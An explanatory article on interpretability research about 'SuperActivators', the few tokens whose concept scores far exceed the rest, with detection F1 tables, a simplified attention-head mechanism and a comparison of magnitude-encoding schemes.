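A text of 200 tokens gives 200 scores for each concept. Most tokens in a passage expressing joy score no higher for joy than unrelated tokens, but a few score far higher. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators.

Levinson's tails come from the many values inside each vector, whereas a SuperActivator is a whole token with one high score. The score is also a weighted sum, so it depends on which dimension holds each value.

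#### How well the extreme tokens detect a concept

Goldberg and colleagues counted a concept as present if any token in the text or image scored above a threshold. They compared this with other ways of combining the token scores and with asking the model whether the concept was present. These are the F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct.

| Dataset | Last token's score | Average over tokens | Best other method | SuperActivators |
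|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Taking the maximum could work well even if most of the concept's tokens scored high, so the team also varied the threshold. Detection was usually best when only the top 5% to 10% of tokens labeled with the concept exceeded it. Lower thresholds let in too many unrelated tokens. In their summary on DebugML, the researchers report that in most samples fewer than one in five of the concept's tokens were SuperActivators.

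The pattern held for several models and several ways of finding concept vectors, except for features from sparse autoencoders, where the choice of threshold made little difference. The researchers think this is because training already makes those features active on few tokens.

These results also suggest an easy variation on Levinson's experiment, which is to classify each token separately and keep the most confident result.

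#### Why a few tokens pull away

Goldberg and colleagues trace the tail to attention heads that both detect a concept and write more of it. In a simplified model of such a head, a token's new score is its old one plus a weighted average of every token's score:

new sᵢ = sᵢ + λ × Σ αᵢⱼsⱼ

The weights αᵢⱼ are a softmax of γsᵢsⱼ, so they are positive and add up to 1. Tokens with high scores therefore give more weight to other tokens with high scores. The strength of the effect depends on λ and γ.

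Suppose that, of 100 tokens, 98 score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1. After one step, the scores are about 0.02, 1.08 and 2.36. The gap between the middle and top scores grows from 1 to 1.28, more than the gap between the bottom and middle scores, which grows from 1 to 1.07.

If the process continues, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and the differences between the high scores become small relative to the scores themselves. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers for this to happen. They found heads of the required kind for every concept and model they studied. Disabling those heads narrowed the gap between the tail and the rest more than disabling random heads did, which supports the explanation. The explanation does not cover how the first few tokens get higher scores to begin with.

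The mechanism strengthens signals along a direction the model already uses. It shows that a heavy tail can be meaningful, but it gives no reason to expect that a tail pooled over dimensions is meaningful too.

### What magnitude encodes in each scheme

The only documented magnitudes that don't depend on which dimensions hold the large values are forms of the norm, or overall vector length. One example is the length of the vector of neural responses in monkeys, which correlates with how memorable an image is. Another is the LayerNorm divisor in language models, which entropy neurons increase.

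| Scheme | What magnitude encodes | Does the dimension matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude coding (hypothesis) | Properties such as language or style, in the sizes of individual values | No |
| Linear representation | How strongly a feature is present | Yes, the feature is a direction |
| Sign patterns | Confidence, and which dimensions are worth reading | Yes, the content is in each dimension's sign |
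| Onion representation | A token's place in the sequence | Yes, direction identifies the token |
| SuperActivators | How reliably a token indicates a concept | Yes, the score is a weighted sum |
| Memorability code | How easy an image is to remember | Not for the norm |
| Entropy neurons | How confident the prediction should be | Not for the divisor, but the neuron must write in particular directions |
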